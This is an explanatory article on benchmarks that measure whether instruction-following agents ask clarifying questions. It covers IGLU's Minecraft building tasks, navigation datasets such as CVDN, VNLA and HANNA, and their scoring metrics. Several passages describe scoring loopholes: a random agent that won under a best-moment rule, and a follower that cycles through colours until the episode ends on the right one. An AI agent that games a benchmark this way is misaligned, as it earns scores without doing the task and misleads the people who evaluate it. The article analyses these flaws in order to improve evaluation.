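# Measuring whether instruction-following agents ask when a command is unclear

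## What does it mean for an agent to ask instead of guess?

An instruction-following agent is a program that carries out commands in ordinary language, either through a robot's body or inside a simulated building site, house or street. People giving commands leave things out or use words that fit more than one object in view. The agent can then act on its best guess or ask what the person meant. Researchers have built test environments, called benchmarks, that present agents with this choice and score the result automatically.

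One example comes from IGLU (Interactive Grounded Language Understanding), a competition for agents that build with coloured blocks in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. To gather data for it, Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues had crowd workers build for one minute and then describe in words what they had done (*Collecting Interactive Multi-modal Datasets for Grounded Language Understanding*, 2022). Other workers received these descriptions as commands. One command was "Place four blocks to the east of the highest block, horizontally". The worker who received it asked, "Which color blocks?"

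The worker who built first is the instructor, who knows the goal and gives the command. The second worker is the follower, who does not know the goal and can either act or speak. (IGLU's names for these roles are architect and builder.) In a benchmark, the simulator stores the true goal, usually a finished structure or a target location, and does not show it to the follower. The oracle is the component that has access to the goal and answers the follower's questions. It may be a person, a fixed script or a language model. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Gu, Stefani and colleagues, 2022), a survey of agents that find their way by verbal directions, also lists an "oracle success rate", but this measure is unrelated to answering questions. It counts a run as successful if any point on the agent's path came close enough to the target.

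*Interactive Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment* (Kiseleva, Li and colleagues, 2022) names an older study of human pairs, the HCRC Map Task, as part of the motivation for IGLU. HCRC, the Human Communication Research Centre in Scotland, recorded 128 dialogues between pairs of Glasgow undergraduates who sat facing each other, each with a map that the other could not see. The instructor's map showed a route, which the follower had to draw from spoken directions alone on a map whose landmarks did not all match the instructor's. To score a pair, the researchers laid a one-centimetre grid over the two routes and counted the squares between them. The score did not take the conversation into account, so a follower who asked about every doubtful landmark could get the same score as one who guessed well.

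Madureira and Schlangen (2023) formalize the same set-up in *Instruction Clarification Requests in Multimodal Collaborative Dialogue Games*. An instructor sees a scene $S$ that the follower cannot see. In each round, the instructor speaks, and the follower acts and then replies. Both players try to maximize $M(S, s_n)$, the similarity between the original scene and the follower's final reconstruction $s_n$.

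### Missing words, and words that fit twice

The four-blocks command is underspecified because it leaves out the colour, which the follower needs to act. Another command in the IGLU data told the follower to destroy two purple blocks and then build three green ones diagonally. The follower asked, "Which two purple blocks need to be destroyed?" The instructor had given the colour, but the scene evidently held more than two purple blocks. A command like this is ambiguous, meaning that its words fit two or more different outcomes in the present scene.

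The border is not sharp, since one could also say that the four-blocks command "fits" as many outcomes as there are colours. A practical test is to change the scene. Removing the surplus purple blocks makes the second command clear, but rearranging the blocks already standing would not supply the colour missing from the first, although a follower with only one colour in stock would not need to ask.

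Mohanty and colleagues do not separate ambiguous commands from incomplete ones, and their workers marked both as unclear. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found some evidence in *AM-Bench* that the difference matters. They rewrote 48 tasks for software agents so that a requirement was either open to several reasonable readings or missing. Across 20,160 runs, missing requirements lowered success more than ambiguous ones, whether the requirement concerned the goal, the context or the constraints. A plausible reason is that an agent can overlook an omission more easily than ambiguous wording, which is visible in the command.

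Whether a command is ambiguous also depends on what each person can see. In *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) examined about 13,000 expressions from the Map Task, identifying which landmark the speaker meant and which one the listener understood. In their simplified example, the instructor's map has two parked vans and the follower's has one. The instructor says to go to the parked van, the follower agrees and heads for the wrong van, and the instructor calls out "No!" The follower had no reason to ask, because the command was ambiguous only on the instructor's map. Full misunderstandings were rare in the corpus, but duplicated landmarks like this systematically led the two speakers to different interpretations, even when they seemed to agree. Annotators deciding whether a command needs a question therefore have to judge it by what the follower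 can see.

### Clarifying, getting help, checking and being corrected

A clarifying question is a question about what the instructor wants. Madureira and Schlangen define it a little more narrowly, as a question asked when the follower has heard and understood the words, but something underspecified or ambiguous in them keeps the follower from acting with enough certainty. "Which color blocks?" fits this definition, but "Pardon?" does not, because the problem there is hearing the instruction.

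An agent makes a help request when it knows the goal but not how to reach it. If the instructor had asked for four red blocks, the follower might still have asked which way to turn to face east. Gu and colleagues give navigation examples of both a help request and a question about an unclear command. In the first, an agent unsure of its next step sends a help signal, and the oracle answers "go left". In the second, an agent asks whether the person wants the banana in the refrigerator or the apple on the table. The survey treats both as ways of getting help from the oracle, and both do help an agent reach a target, but they require different abilities. An agent that asks for directions whenever it is lost may never notice that a command has two readings. "Go left" can still lead it to the right object, because the oracle knows which object the person meant and directs the agent there. Success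 after such an answer is therefore little evidence that the agent recognised an unclear command.

Followers also check their work. Shi, Feng and Lipani (2022), in *Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions*, sorted 4,904 utterances by human builders in an earlier Minecraft corpus into eight types. The builders asked slightly more questions to verify something they had already done (1,021, such as "Is this the cross you wanted?") than questions about a previous instruction (914, such as "What color?"). Checking afterwards is sensible in Minecraft, where anyone can remove a misplaced block in a second, but not where the act is hard to undo. Shi and colleagues also count 252 questions such as "What's next?" as clarification questions, although no unclear command prompted them. Choices like this make totals from different studies hard to compare.

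A check can also come before the act, and it need not be phrased as a question. The corpus study *How Should Agents Ask Questions For Situated Learning?* (2021) divides clarifications into confirmation questions and queries, and its examples include "shelf D I assume is the bottom right one". The speaker phrases this as a statement but wants a yes or no answer.

Finally, a correction comes from the instructor after the follower has acted without asking, as in "No, the blue ones." The follower replaces four blocks, and the structure ends up right. A score based only on the finished structure is the same here as in the episode where the follower asked about the colour at the start.

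### Why a lucky guess earns full marks

Earlier instruction-following systems often parsed the command into a formal language, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) recounts. Many of the agents in this field instead learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. An ordinary policy maps the current state to probabilities over actions. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a language-conditioned policy as one that also takes the instruction as input. The agent then picks action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s, l)$, where $s$ is the state and $l$ the instruction.

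The reward usually depends on the instruction too. *DAIL* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes it as $r(s, a, l)$ and explicitly assumes that each instruction uniquely specifies a task. (The "task ambiguity" that *DAIL* addresses is a different problem, in which a learner with few examples per instruction confuses one instruction with another.) The four-blocks command breaks this assumption because the same words may go with a red target in one episode and a blue one in the next. The reward then depends on a hidden goal $g$, while the policy still receives only $s$ and $l$.

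Suppose the benchmark gives a score of 1 if the final blocks match the target and 0 otherwise, and the instructor wanted red. A follower that asks, hears "red" and builds correctly scores 1, but so does one that picks red by chance. Over many episodes, their average scores differ. IGLU's inventory has six colours, so if the instructor always wants four blocks of one colour and each colour is equally likely, the guesser averages 1/6, while a competent follower that asks and gets true answers averages 1. The difference of 5/6 is the value of information, the expected gain from acting after an answer instead of acting now. An agent that can ask could learn to do so from that difference, if the penalty for asking is small enough. But instructors have habits. If they want red nine times in ten, a follower that always builds in red averages 0.9, so asking can add only 0.1 and training would mostly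 teach the agent which colour is popular.

*EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that run errands on websites for a person wearing smart glasses. These agents do not move through space, but the study examined what information each successful agent had when it chose, an analysis that is hard to find for embodied agents. In 28 of the tasks, the request fitted several things in the wearer's view. Four models made 112 runs on these tasks and succeeded in 78, a success rate (the share of episodes in which the final state meets the benchmark's test) of about 70%. The agents asked a question in three of the 112 runs. In 69 of the 78 successes, the agent made its selection while at least two candidates that called for different choices were still possible.

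Only 34 runs failed, so the guesses were right at least two times in three, more often than if the agent had chosen at random between two candidates. The obvious choice was probably often the one the wearer meant. A success rate on such tasks measures, in good part, how predictable the instructor is.

Partial credit can make matters worse. *AmbiBench* (2026), which tested agents that operate phone apps, reports that some agents earned high partial scores on incomplete and ambiguous instructions even though their success rate was zero. These agents filled in some of the requirements from general knowledge and missed the rest. The equivalent in the block world would be placing four yellow blocks in the right squares.

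### The decision, the question and the outcome

A measurement can score three things: whether the follower asked when it should have, what it asked, and what it did with the answer.

Scoring the decision to ask takes a label for every command that says whether a question was needed. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) obtains such labels by construction. Its researchers strip details from some instructions and leave others whole, so they know which is which. An agent can then go wrong by over-asking, when the command was clear enough, or by under-asking, when it acts although it needed an answer. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that were needed. Recall is the share of the commands needing a question on which the agent did ask. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

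$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It is high only when both are high. (The same formula serves for the blocks an agent places, with precision as the share of placed blocks that belong in the target and recall as the share of the target's blocks that the agent placed.)

F1 is used because most commands are clear. Workers marked 1,056 of the 8,136 IGLU commands, or 13%, as unclear. In a set of 100 commands where 13 need a question, an agent that never asks makes the right decision 87 times, yet its recall is zero. An agent that always asks has perfect recall, but a precision of 0.13 and an F1 of 0.23. An agent that asks 20 times, 10 of them about unclear commands, has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.61.

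What the agent asks also matters. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives an example from question answering over financial tables, where a user wants a figure but has not named the year. One model asks for "more context", the user rephrases the request, and the model reports a wrong number. Another model asks which period the user means, gets the date, and reports the right number. Both were right to ask, but only the second asked for the missing detail. In the block world, a similarly useless question would be "Can you explain?"

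Some benchmarks deliberately ignore what the agent asks. Chen and colleagues give the same fixed reply to the agent's first question, whatever its wording, and say that they therefore measure only whether it seeks clarification. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, a request for clarification reveals the complete original goal. This keeps the later success rate fair to agents that needed to ask, but a vague request gets as much information as a precise one.

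The instructor cares about the outcome after the answer. Told "blue", the follower still has to find the highest block, work out which way is east and put four blue blocks in a row, and it may fail at any of these for reasons unrelated to asking. It would then have an excellent F1 for deciding whether to ask but a poor success rate, while the lucky guesser would have the reverse. The instructor's standard is intent fidelity, which is how closely the final outcome matches what the instructor meant, rather than what the words allow. A row of four yellow blocks east of the highest one would fit the original command, which didn't mention colour, but not the intent of an instructor who wanted blue.

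## What do the collaborative building benchmarks score?

Most building benchmarks derive from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus, which Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier released in 2019. It contains 509 games, each played by two people, an instructor and a follower. The instructor sees a target structure and can watch the follower work, but cannot touch the blocks. The follower has 120 blocks, twenty in each of six colours, and never sees the target. They talk by text chat until the structure matches the target. In *BAP v2* (2025), Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues explain that the finished structure may stand anywhere in the building area and face any horizontal direction.

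The followers had many things to ask about. In one game, the instructor called for a yellow 6, the follower asked where the 6 started, and the instructor replied that it went behind the 7. Shi and colleagues count an average of 8.2 follower messages and 49.5 block movements per game, for targets that average 23.5 blocks. Some of the extra movements are unavoidable, because a floating block needs a temporary support that the follower later removes, and some are probably rework.

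The first automatic followers for this corpus could not ask questions. Their task, Builder Action Prediction, is to predict which blocks the human follower placed or removed at a given point in a recorded game. The researchers used only points where the human placed or removed blocks, which excluded the moments when the human asked a question instead. The model's input still includes the conversation up to that point, so if the human follower asked where the 6 started, the model receives both the question and the answer without having to come up with the question.

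### One model that builds or asks

Shi and colleagues put the missing moments back. They merged two of their eight utterance types, questions about an instruction and questions about the whole task, into one class called "ask", and put the rest of the follower's talk into a class called "others". The model receives the dialogue so far and the blocks on the site, and has to predict whether the human follower built, asked or said something else. The test set has 2,145 such moments. Converted from percentages to counts, the model's choices were:

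| What the human follower did | Model builds | Model asks | Model says something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built (1,616) | 1,516 | 70 | 30 |
| Asked (163) | 36 | 104 | 23 |
| Said something else (366) | 131 | 135 | 100 |

The overall accuracy is about 80%, but a model that always built would reach 75%. The middle column is more informative. The model chose to ask 309 times, and the human had asked in 104 of those cases, a precision of 0.34. Recall is 0.64 and the F1 for asking is 0.44. These scores slightly understate the model's performance, since "said something else" includes checks such as "Is this the cross you wanted?", and a question at that point may be reasonable. Without that row, precision rises to 0.60 and F1 to 0.62.

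In a second experiment, the same network also had to build. At each step it predicts the type of action, the position (one of 1,089 cells) and the colour (one of six). The action types are placing a block, removing one, asking, stopping and other talk, so the model has to choose between asking and building. It recognised 61% of the moments when the human had asked. Its F1 for building was 28.4 out of 100, compared with 35.0 for the version that Shi and colleagues trained on the same games only to build. Part of the drop may come from the training objective, which weighted action type at 0.8 and position and colour at 0.1 each.

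When the model decides to ask, it outputs only the label "ask". Shi and colleagues leave the wording of questions to future work, and the model receives no answer. At each step, they give it the human's actual earlier actions and the actual state of the site, so a wrong decision to build doesn't carry over to later steps and a right decision to ask brings no new information. Their scores measure how well the model imitates the timing of human questions, not whether the questions would have improved the structure.

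### Whether to ask, and which question

IGLU was a competition on the same problem, held in 2021 and 2022 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. For the first edition, Kiseleva and colleagues outlined an "interactive builder" that could question the instructor, but they postponed it "due to difficulty" and tested only a "silent builder". The 2022 edition included a separate task for asking questions.

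The organisers needed data for that task, but full games between crowd workers were slow to collect and had produced only 126 clarifying questions, according to *IDAT* (Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the final dataset. They therefore switched to one-minute builds, each starting from a half-built site taken from the earlier games. They discarded any submission in which the second worker marked the first worker's instruction as unclear without asking a question, so each of the 1,056 unclear instructions (out of 8,136) comes with one question. Most of the questions are about colour, direction, the number of blocks, or which existing blocks to change.

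When an instruction is unclear, the exchange ends once the second worker asks a question. The dataset therefore contains no answer to the question and no structure built after an answer. A program could in principle have worked out an answer from the first worker's recorded actions, but the competition did not require this.

The first question task is to classify each instruction as clear or unclear. Mohanty and colleagues score it with a macro-averaged F1, which is the mean of two F1 scores, one for spotting clear instructions and one for spotting unclear ones:

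$$F_1^{\text{macro}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(F_1^{\text{clear}} + F_1^{\text{unclear}}\right)$$

Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for clear and unclear instructions, can be much higher than the F1 for unclear instructions alone. The test set has 1,129 clear and 164 unclear instructions. A system that labels every instruction clear gets an F1 of 0.93 on clear instructions and 0 on unclear ones, so its macro F1 is 0.47 even though it never asks. A system with 0.93 on clear instructions needs only 0.59 on unclear ones to reach a macro F1 of 0.76.

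The top three teams averaged 0.76. The organisers' baseline, a fine-tuned version of the 2018 language model BERT, had already scored 0.732 (Mohanty and colleagues describe this baseline in their first paper on the data). *When and What to Ask Through World States and Text Instructions* (Shi, Ramos and colleagues, 2023) describes the third-placed entry, which scored 0.757. Its model encoded the blocks already on the site as well as the text, which should help when an instruction is ambiguous only because of those blocks. The leading entries all scored between 0.751 and 0.766, and the leaderboard rounded them all to 0.750. Three workers who re-judged 100 of the instructions reached only "fair" agreement on which were unclear, so small differences between the top scores mean little.

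The second question task starts from an instruction already known to be unclear. The system has to rank a pool of questions written by human workers, with the most suitable first. *IGLU 2022* (Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues, 2022), the plan for the competition, proposed letting systems write their own questions and scoring them by word overlap with the human one. The organisers settled on ranking instead because several questions can be right for the same instruction, which makes free text hard to score.

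The measure is mean reciprocal rank. If the question that the human actually asked about instruction $i$ comes at place $r_i$ in the system's list, the system scores $1/r_i$, and the final figure is the average over all $N$ instructions:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Suppose a system ranks the human's question second for the four-blocks command ("Which color blocks?"), first for another command, and fifth for a third. It scores $(1/2 + 1 + 1/5)/3 = 0.57$, close to the 0.58 that the top three teams averaged. The baseline, which used BM25, scored 0.341, counting only the first twenty places. BM25 is a standard search-engine formula that rates a text by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight.

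Word matching works better for some questions than others. "Which two purple blocks need to be destroyed?" repeats "purple" and "blocks" from its instruction. "Which color blocks?" is about something missing from the instruction, so there is almost nothing to match. As a crude remedy, Shi, Ramos and colleagues ranked questions that shared no words with the instruction by length, shortest first, on the theory that short questions are general and fit many instructions. With this rule, BM25 reached about 0.38 and beat all the neural rankers they tried. A system can evidently score higher on this measure by favoring questions people often ask, without working out what the instruction lacks.

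The ranking measure still credits only the question that a particular worker typed, even when several questions would be right. Suppose the pool contained twenty differently worded questions about colour, and a system correctly ranked all twenty at the top, in random order. The worker's wording would be equally likely to land anywhere from first to twentieth, so the expected score would be $(1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/20)/20 = 0.18$. Yet the system would have asked about the right thing every time, and an instructor would not care which of the twenty questions it chose.

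### How IGLU counts blocks

In the building task an agent moves through the block world, sees it from a first-person view, and receives the instructions as text. After the episode the organisers compare two sets of changes: those the agent made to the starting site, $M$, and those it should have made, $T$. They count the matches, $I$, and the F1 for blocks becomes

$$F_1 = \frac{2I}{|M| + |T|}$$

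(The pseudocode in *IDAT* swaps the names of precision and recall, which leaves the F1 unchanged.)

A match needs the right colour as well as the right place. In the four-blocks example, the instructor might want blue blocks. An agent that puts three blue blocks and a red one in the row, and a stray blue block elsewhere, has made five changes, three of them right, so its F1 is $6/9 = 0.67$. An agent that builds a perfect row in yellow gets 0. When a command leaves out the colour, the score does therefore depend on the agent finding out or guessing which colour the instructor meant.

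Position is a different matter. For training, Kiseleva and colleagues used a reward that disregards where in the building area the structure stands. At each step a program rotates the agent's structure through four quarter-turns, slides it to every horizontal position, counts the blocks that coincide with the target in each case, and keeps the largest count. The reward is the change in that count since the previous step:

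$$r_t = \text{maxint}_t - \text{maxint}_{t-1}$$

An agent earns 1 point when it adds a block that brings its structure closer to the target in the best alignment, and loses 1 point when it removes such a block. Training doesn't penalize a stray block that leaves the number of matching blocks in the best alignment unchanged, but the block does lower the final F1 score.

It is not entirely clear whether the final F1 uses the same alignment. Mohanty and colleagues' pseudocode for it searches for the best overlap between the agent's changes and the target, but they write that the offline metrics do not account for shifts. If the pseudocode is right, the row of four would score just as well to the west as to "the east of the highest block". An agent then could not raise its score by asking about direction, which is one of the four common subjects of the workers' questions.

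The organisers ran each agent twice on 96 held-out tasks and gave more weight to tasks with more blocks to change. Brain Agent won with a score of 0.254, followed by MHB-Pegasus with 0.178. The organisers' own baseline scored 0.150. In that baseline, a language model turns the instruction into a list of blocks with coordinates, a fixed program puts the list in order, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning goes and places each block.

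MHB-Pegasus replaced only the language model in this chain. This raised the word overlap between the predicted and correct block lists from 0.3 to 0.95, but the F1 rose by less than 0.03. The policy may have been unable to carry out even a correct list, or the overlap score may have missed serious errors, since a single wrong coordinate barely changes the text but puts the block in the wrong place. Either way, a low F1 in this task doesn't show that the agent misunderstood the instructor.

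### The best moment of an episode

In 2021 the organisers gave an agent the highest score it reached at any step of an episode, instead of its score at the end. Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues report that this favoured certain kinds of behaviour, such as choosing actions uniformly at random. An agent that acts at random builds many different structures, and one of them may score fairly well by chance. Suppose the target has four blocks, and the agent places two correctly and then adds ten wrong ones. Its F1 is 0.67 after two blocks and 0.25 at the end, and the 2021 rule would have recorded 0.67.

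The winner in 2021 was a random agent with one improvement. The Hybrid Intelligence team extracted the colours mentioned in the chat and made the agent choose mostly among those. Its completion rate was 0.365, compared with 0.34 for the runner-up, a trained three-stage model. Three judges who watched videos of both agents also preferred the random one.

The old rule also undermined the reason for asking. A follower that did not know the colour could build the row in red, take it down, build it in blue, and so on through all six colours. The structure would be right at one moment, and the follower would get full marks without asking the instructor anything. For 2022 the organisers scored the final state of the site and let the follower decide when to stop, which forces it to commit to one structure. But guessing still seems to work, because according to the 2022 description an episode also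 ends automatically as soon as the structure is complete. A follower that tried one colour after another would be stopped at the right one, if the time limit allowed it to get that far.

### Two tracks that never met

The 2022 rules allow a team to enter both the question track and the building track, but state that the organisers evaluate the two separately and that submissions "are not linked in any way". An entrant called felipe_B came second on the question leaderboard with 0.761, and a team called FelipeB came second in building with 0.178. If these are the same people, they had one system for spotting unclear instructions and another for building, but the competition never used the first to check instructions before the second acted on them.

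No IGLU score shows whether an answer to a question improved a structure, even if a classifier picks out every unclear instruction. In the building track the agent could not ask questions, and a wrong guess at a missing colour lowered its F1 in the same way as a failure to walk to the right cell. Measuring what asking contributes would require running the same builder on the same unclear instructions, with and without answers to its questions, and comparing the two F1 scores. The organisers expected teams to combine asking and building in one agent later.

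Such a comparison would have been hard to interpret with the builders of 2022, because a weak builder's score rises little even when it asks a good question. The answer about colour raises a competent builder's score by $5/6$ of a point on average. For a builder whose F1 averages 0.25 even with the right colour, the gain is only $0.25 \times 5/6$, or about 0.21.

Mehta, Teruel and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Grounded Language Understanding in a Collaborative Environment by Interacting with Agents*, did join asking and building, in a version of the task that uses text alone. Their model, a fine-tuned BART (a language model of about the same generation as BERT), reads the dialogue and a verbal description of the site, and outputs block positions such as "2 left 1 up 3 higher". It can receive four kinds of help:

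- the region in which the block belongs
- the number of blocks to place
- the direction in which to correct a first attempt
- the number of blocks that are wrong

To decide whether to ask a question, the model first predicts where the blocks go. Separate classifiers then guess the content of each kind of help, and the model predicts again with each guess added to its input. If a guess changes the number of blocks the model places by more than a set threshold, the model counts as confused and asks a prewritten question on that subject, such as which quadrant the block belongs in. A simulated instructor with access to the correct structure answers truthfully.

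Asking questions barely helped the model in Mehta and colleagues' tests. They counted how many of its blocks matched the target when the two were aligned as well as possible. Targets had 3.40 blocks on average, and the model matched an average of 1.26 without help and 1.29 when its own questions were answered. The distance from each predicted block to the nearest correct one got slightly worse, rising from 12.64 to 13.07. Mehta and colleagues count the result as an improvement, but a gain of 0.03 blocks is tiny compared with a standard deviation of about 1.5.

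The other conditions in the experiment suggest why. The model reached 1.66 when the simulated instructor volunteered a true correction of direction every time, so true information helped it. It reached 1.74, the best result, when it used its own guesses at the correction without asking. The model was probably poor at deciding when to ask and what to ask about, and Mehta and colleagues say that it cannot always tell when it needs help.

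Even a better result would not have settled whether the model asks when a command is unclear. The model's own instability triggers its questions, and that instability may arise with an instruction that any person would find clear. Many of its questions are therefore closer to requests for help than to clarifying questions. None of the four kinds of help concerns colour, the most obvious thing for an IGLU instruction to leave out.

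### Vague places and newer models

Later work has mostly returned to the original corpus and to the building task alone. In *Nebula*, Chaturvedi, Thompson and Asher (2024) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an open language model from Meta, on the whole conversation up to each action. The model reached an F1 of 0.392, against 0.20 for the first model, from 2020. An action counts as correct under this score only if it matches the colour and coordinates the human follower chose, which they argue is often unfair. If the instructor says to put a tower in a corner and the model picks a different corner from the human, the model gets no credit even though it followed the instruction.

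The human followers' questions cause a further scoring problem. In one game, the follower put down a yellow block, asked "there?", and then went on moving blocks. The benchmark counts only the actions before the question as the correct response to the instruction. A model that carries out the whole instruction at once can therefore lose marks for the part that the human built after asking.

Chaturvedi and colleagues wrote a more lenient test, which checks the shape first and then its size, orientation and place, and accepts any of the four corners for "in a corner". They applied it only to artificial instructions they had generated, such as "Build a 3×3 red square". On 1,368 of these, the model built the right shape 73% of the time. When the shape was right and the instruction named a place, the model put it in the right place only 38% of the time. Extra training on similar instructions raised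 the two figures to 87% and 46%. Since the test already allows for vagueness, most of the remaining failures must be the model's errors.

Accepting any corner assumes that the follower didn't need to ask. That is reasonable for the first tower in a game, because the finished structure may stand anywhere and face any way, but it is less reasonable for the second. If the target has two towers in opposite corners and the instructor says to put another one in a corner, two of the three remaining corners are wrong, and a careful follower would ask. The lenient test would give full marks for any of the three. Whether a vague phrase allows any choice or omits something essential depends on the target, so a test based only on the instruction can't distinguish the two cases.

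*BAP v2* revises the older task more thoroughly, with a cleaner test set, a fairer F1, and artificial training dialogues rich in spatial language. Jayannavar and colleagues' best model scores 53.0 out of 100, six points more than Nebula under the same new rules. Nebula's earlier score of 0.392 was calculated under the old rules, so the two figures are not comparable. They identify spatial reasoning as the main obstacle. They describe the task as a step towards agents that can play a whole game with a person, but the model still predicts actions only at points where the human follower acted, and it can benefit only from questions that the human asked.

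Some researchers have built followers that produce their own words. *Talking-to-Build* (2025), a study of human players who build with the help of a language model, reports that Ichikawa and Higashinaka built a single model that generates both building actions and utterances and outperforms their baseline. Current large models can also build in the real game. In *MineCEraft* (2026), a language model receives an instruction, writes a plan and turns it into code that moves an agent through Minecraft. The researchers then use the log to recover every block it placed or removed. There still seems to be no building benchmark that lets such a model question the instructor and scores both the question and the structure it builds after the answer. The only figures for asking in this line of work come from the small models of 2022 and 2023, and they are a poor guide to what a 2026 model would do.

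## Do the dialogue navigation benchmarks reward asking?

The IGLU data end with the follower's question. In navigation, researchers have also recorded the answer and what the follower did with it. *Vision-and-Dialog Navigation* (Thomason, Murray and colleagues, 2019) introduced CVDN (Cooperative Vision-and-Dialog Navigation), a dataset of 2,050 conversations between pairs of crowd workers searching for a room together in 83 scanned houses. The houses come from Matterport3D, a collection of photographic 3D scans of real buildings. A person or program moves through a scan by jumping between fixed viewpoints, which are about 2.25 metres apart on average.

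Both workers see a hint such as "The goal room contains a plant." The researchers used only objects that occur two to four times in a house, so the hint always fits more than one room, and they started the follower (CVDN's navigator) far from all of those rooms. The follower can walk, type a question, or declare the current room to be the goal. After a wrong declaration, the follower has to ask a question before walking on. The instructor (CVDN's oracle) watches the follower's view. When the follower asks a question, the instructor can play an animation of the next five hops along the shortest path to the goal room, and then answers in words.

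Thomason and colleagues call the hint "ambiguous", in the usual sense, because it fits several goal rooms. They also call it "underspecified" because it doesn't describe the route. A command that names the right room but gives no directions is therefore still underspecified in their sense, even though the follower knows what the instructor wants.

The set-up gives the follower little reason to ask which room is meant. The shortest path from start to goal averages 17.4 hops and the instructor sees only five of them, so an instructor asked "Which of the plants?" at the start would usually not know. Followers instead asked things like "Should I turn left down the hallway ahead?" The directions resolve the ambiguity along the way, because each turn rules out the rooms in the other direction. In a sample of 100 conversations the researchers checked by hand, 23% of the follower's messages had almost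 no content ("Ok, now where?"), and only about 4% of the instructor's answers needed the question to be understood. The instructor could mostly answer by looking at where the follower stood. In about 5% of all conversations the follower found the room without asking anything, which Thomason and colleagues attribute to lucky guesses.

### Metres gained after a recorded conversation

The standard task on these data, Navigation from Dialog History, tests only the walking. The researchers cut each conversation at its questions, so that a conversation with two exchanges yields three test items, and all of them together yield 7,415. In each item the agent starts where the human follower stood at that moment. It reads the name of the object and the conversation so far, walks, and stops. Its score is its goal progress, the number of metres by which it has come closer to the goal room:

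$$\text{GP} = d(b, G) - d(e, G)$$

Here $b$ is the point where the agent starts, $e$ is the point where it stops, and $d$ is the walking distance to the nearest point of the goal room $G$.

Suppose a human follower starts 36 m from the goal room, walks until it is 27 m away, and asks whether to turn left. The instructor says yes. The follower walks on until the room is 15 m away, asks "Ok, now where?", and reaches the room after the answer. The second test item starts the agent at the 27 m point and gives it the first question and answer. If the agent turns left and stops 20 m from the room, its goal progress is 7 m. If it goes the wrong way and stops 31 m away, its goal progress is −4 m. Either way, the third item starts the agent at the 15 m point and gives it both exchanges.

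The agent therefore never decides whether to ask. It can't ask a better question than the human did, and it gets the human's answers even when it would have continued without asking. Roman, Bisk and colleagues (2020) point out in *RMM* that CVDN tests only navigation and came with no evaluation of live dialogue. The task also has no equivalent of the one rule that penalized human followers for guessing, which forced them to ask a question after a wrong declaration.

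The first agent for the task was a sequence-to-sequence network, which reads the words one by one and then outputs movements. In houses it had not seen before, it gained 2.11 m per item when it learned from the human followers' paths, and 2.35 m when it learned from a mixture in which the planner's path replaced the human's wherever the human had not followed the directions. The human followers gained 8.48 m. With only the name of the object, the network still gained 1.90 m, so the conversation added less than half a metre.

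Later agents made more progress, but not always because they understood more. *VISITRON* (Shrivastava, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2021) lists leaderboard scores between 2.40 and 3.91 m. Extra training on a dataset with much longer routes raised the goal progress of the paper's own agent in new houses from 2.71 to 3.25 m. But the share of runs that ended within three metres of the right spot fell from 33% to 27%, and a measure of how closely the agent kept to the reference path fell from 24.5 to 3.8 out of 100. The agent had learned to keep walking, which goal progress rewards whenever the direction is roughly right, whether or not the agent is doing what the instructor's last answer described.

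### Paying for help with a budget

Other researchers gave the agent an action for asking. In VNLA, the task introduced in *Vision-based Navigation with Language-based Assistance via Imitation Learning with Indirect Intervention* (Nguyen, Dey and colleagues, 2018), a requester gives a command such as "Find a pillow in one of the bedrooms", and a separate advisor helps when the agent is lost. The agent asks by sending a signal rather than writing a question, and the advisor describes the next four steps of the shortest path, such as "turn 60 degrees right, go forward, turn left".

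The agent has a fixed number of requests, which depends on the length of the errand:

$$B = \frac{\tau \hat{T}}{k}$$

In the formula, $\hat{T}$ is the number of time steps allowed, $k = 4$ is the number of actions in each reply, and $\tau = 0.4$ is the share of the errand for which help is available. The agent can therefore ask for help twice on a 20-step errand. For 25 steps the formula gives 2.5, so the program picks two or three requests at random.

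To learn when to spend a request, the agent imitates a teacher, a program that knows the map and labels each moment of the training runs. The teacher labels a moment as one of need if any of five conditions holds:

- the agent is more than eight metres off the shortest path
- the agent is "confused", meaning that its probabilities for the next action are too even
- the agent has not moved for nine steps
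- the agent has at least as many requests left as steps
- the agent has reached the goal but is about to walk on

The teacher considers the agent confused if $\log 6 - H(p) < 1$, where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the agent's probabilities over its six possible actions and $\log 6$ is the maximum entropy. With natural logarithms, an agent that gives one action a probability of 70% and splits the rest evenly counts as confused, but one that gives an action 90% and splits the rest evenly does not.

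*Help, Anna!* (Nguyen and Daumé, 2019) introduces a successor, HANNA, which limits where the agent can ask for help instead of how often. Simulated assistants stand at various points in the house, and the agent can ask only within two metres of one. Each assistant knows some routes from its location. It replies with a route description that a person wrote for an earlier dataset and a picture of the place where the agent should leave the route.

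HANNA's teacher labels every step after a training run ends. It marks a step as one where the agent should ask for help if the agent never got closer to its target afterwards, or if the agent was uncertain and its preferred move was wrong. Both conditions apply only if the agent hadn't already asked at that spot. The first condition comes close to measuring the value of information because it depends on what the agent would have achieved without an answer, but it doesn't measure how much the answer would have added.

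Both studies compared different ways of timing the requests. In new houses, the agents succeeded this often:

| When the agent asks | VNLA success | HANNA success | HANNA requests per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 6.4% | 8.1% | 0 |
| From the start until the budget is gone | 20.0% | – | – |
| Every five steps | – | 33.6% | 7.1 |
| At random | 25.1% | 36.0% | 6.6 |
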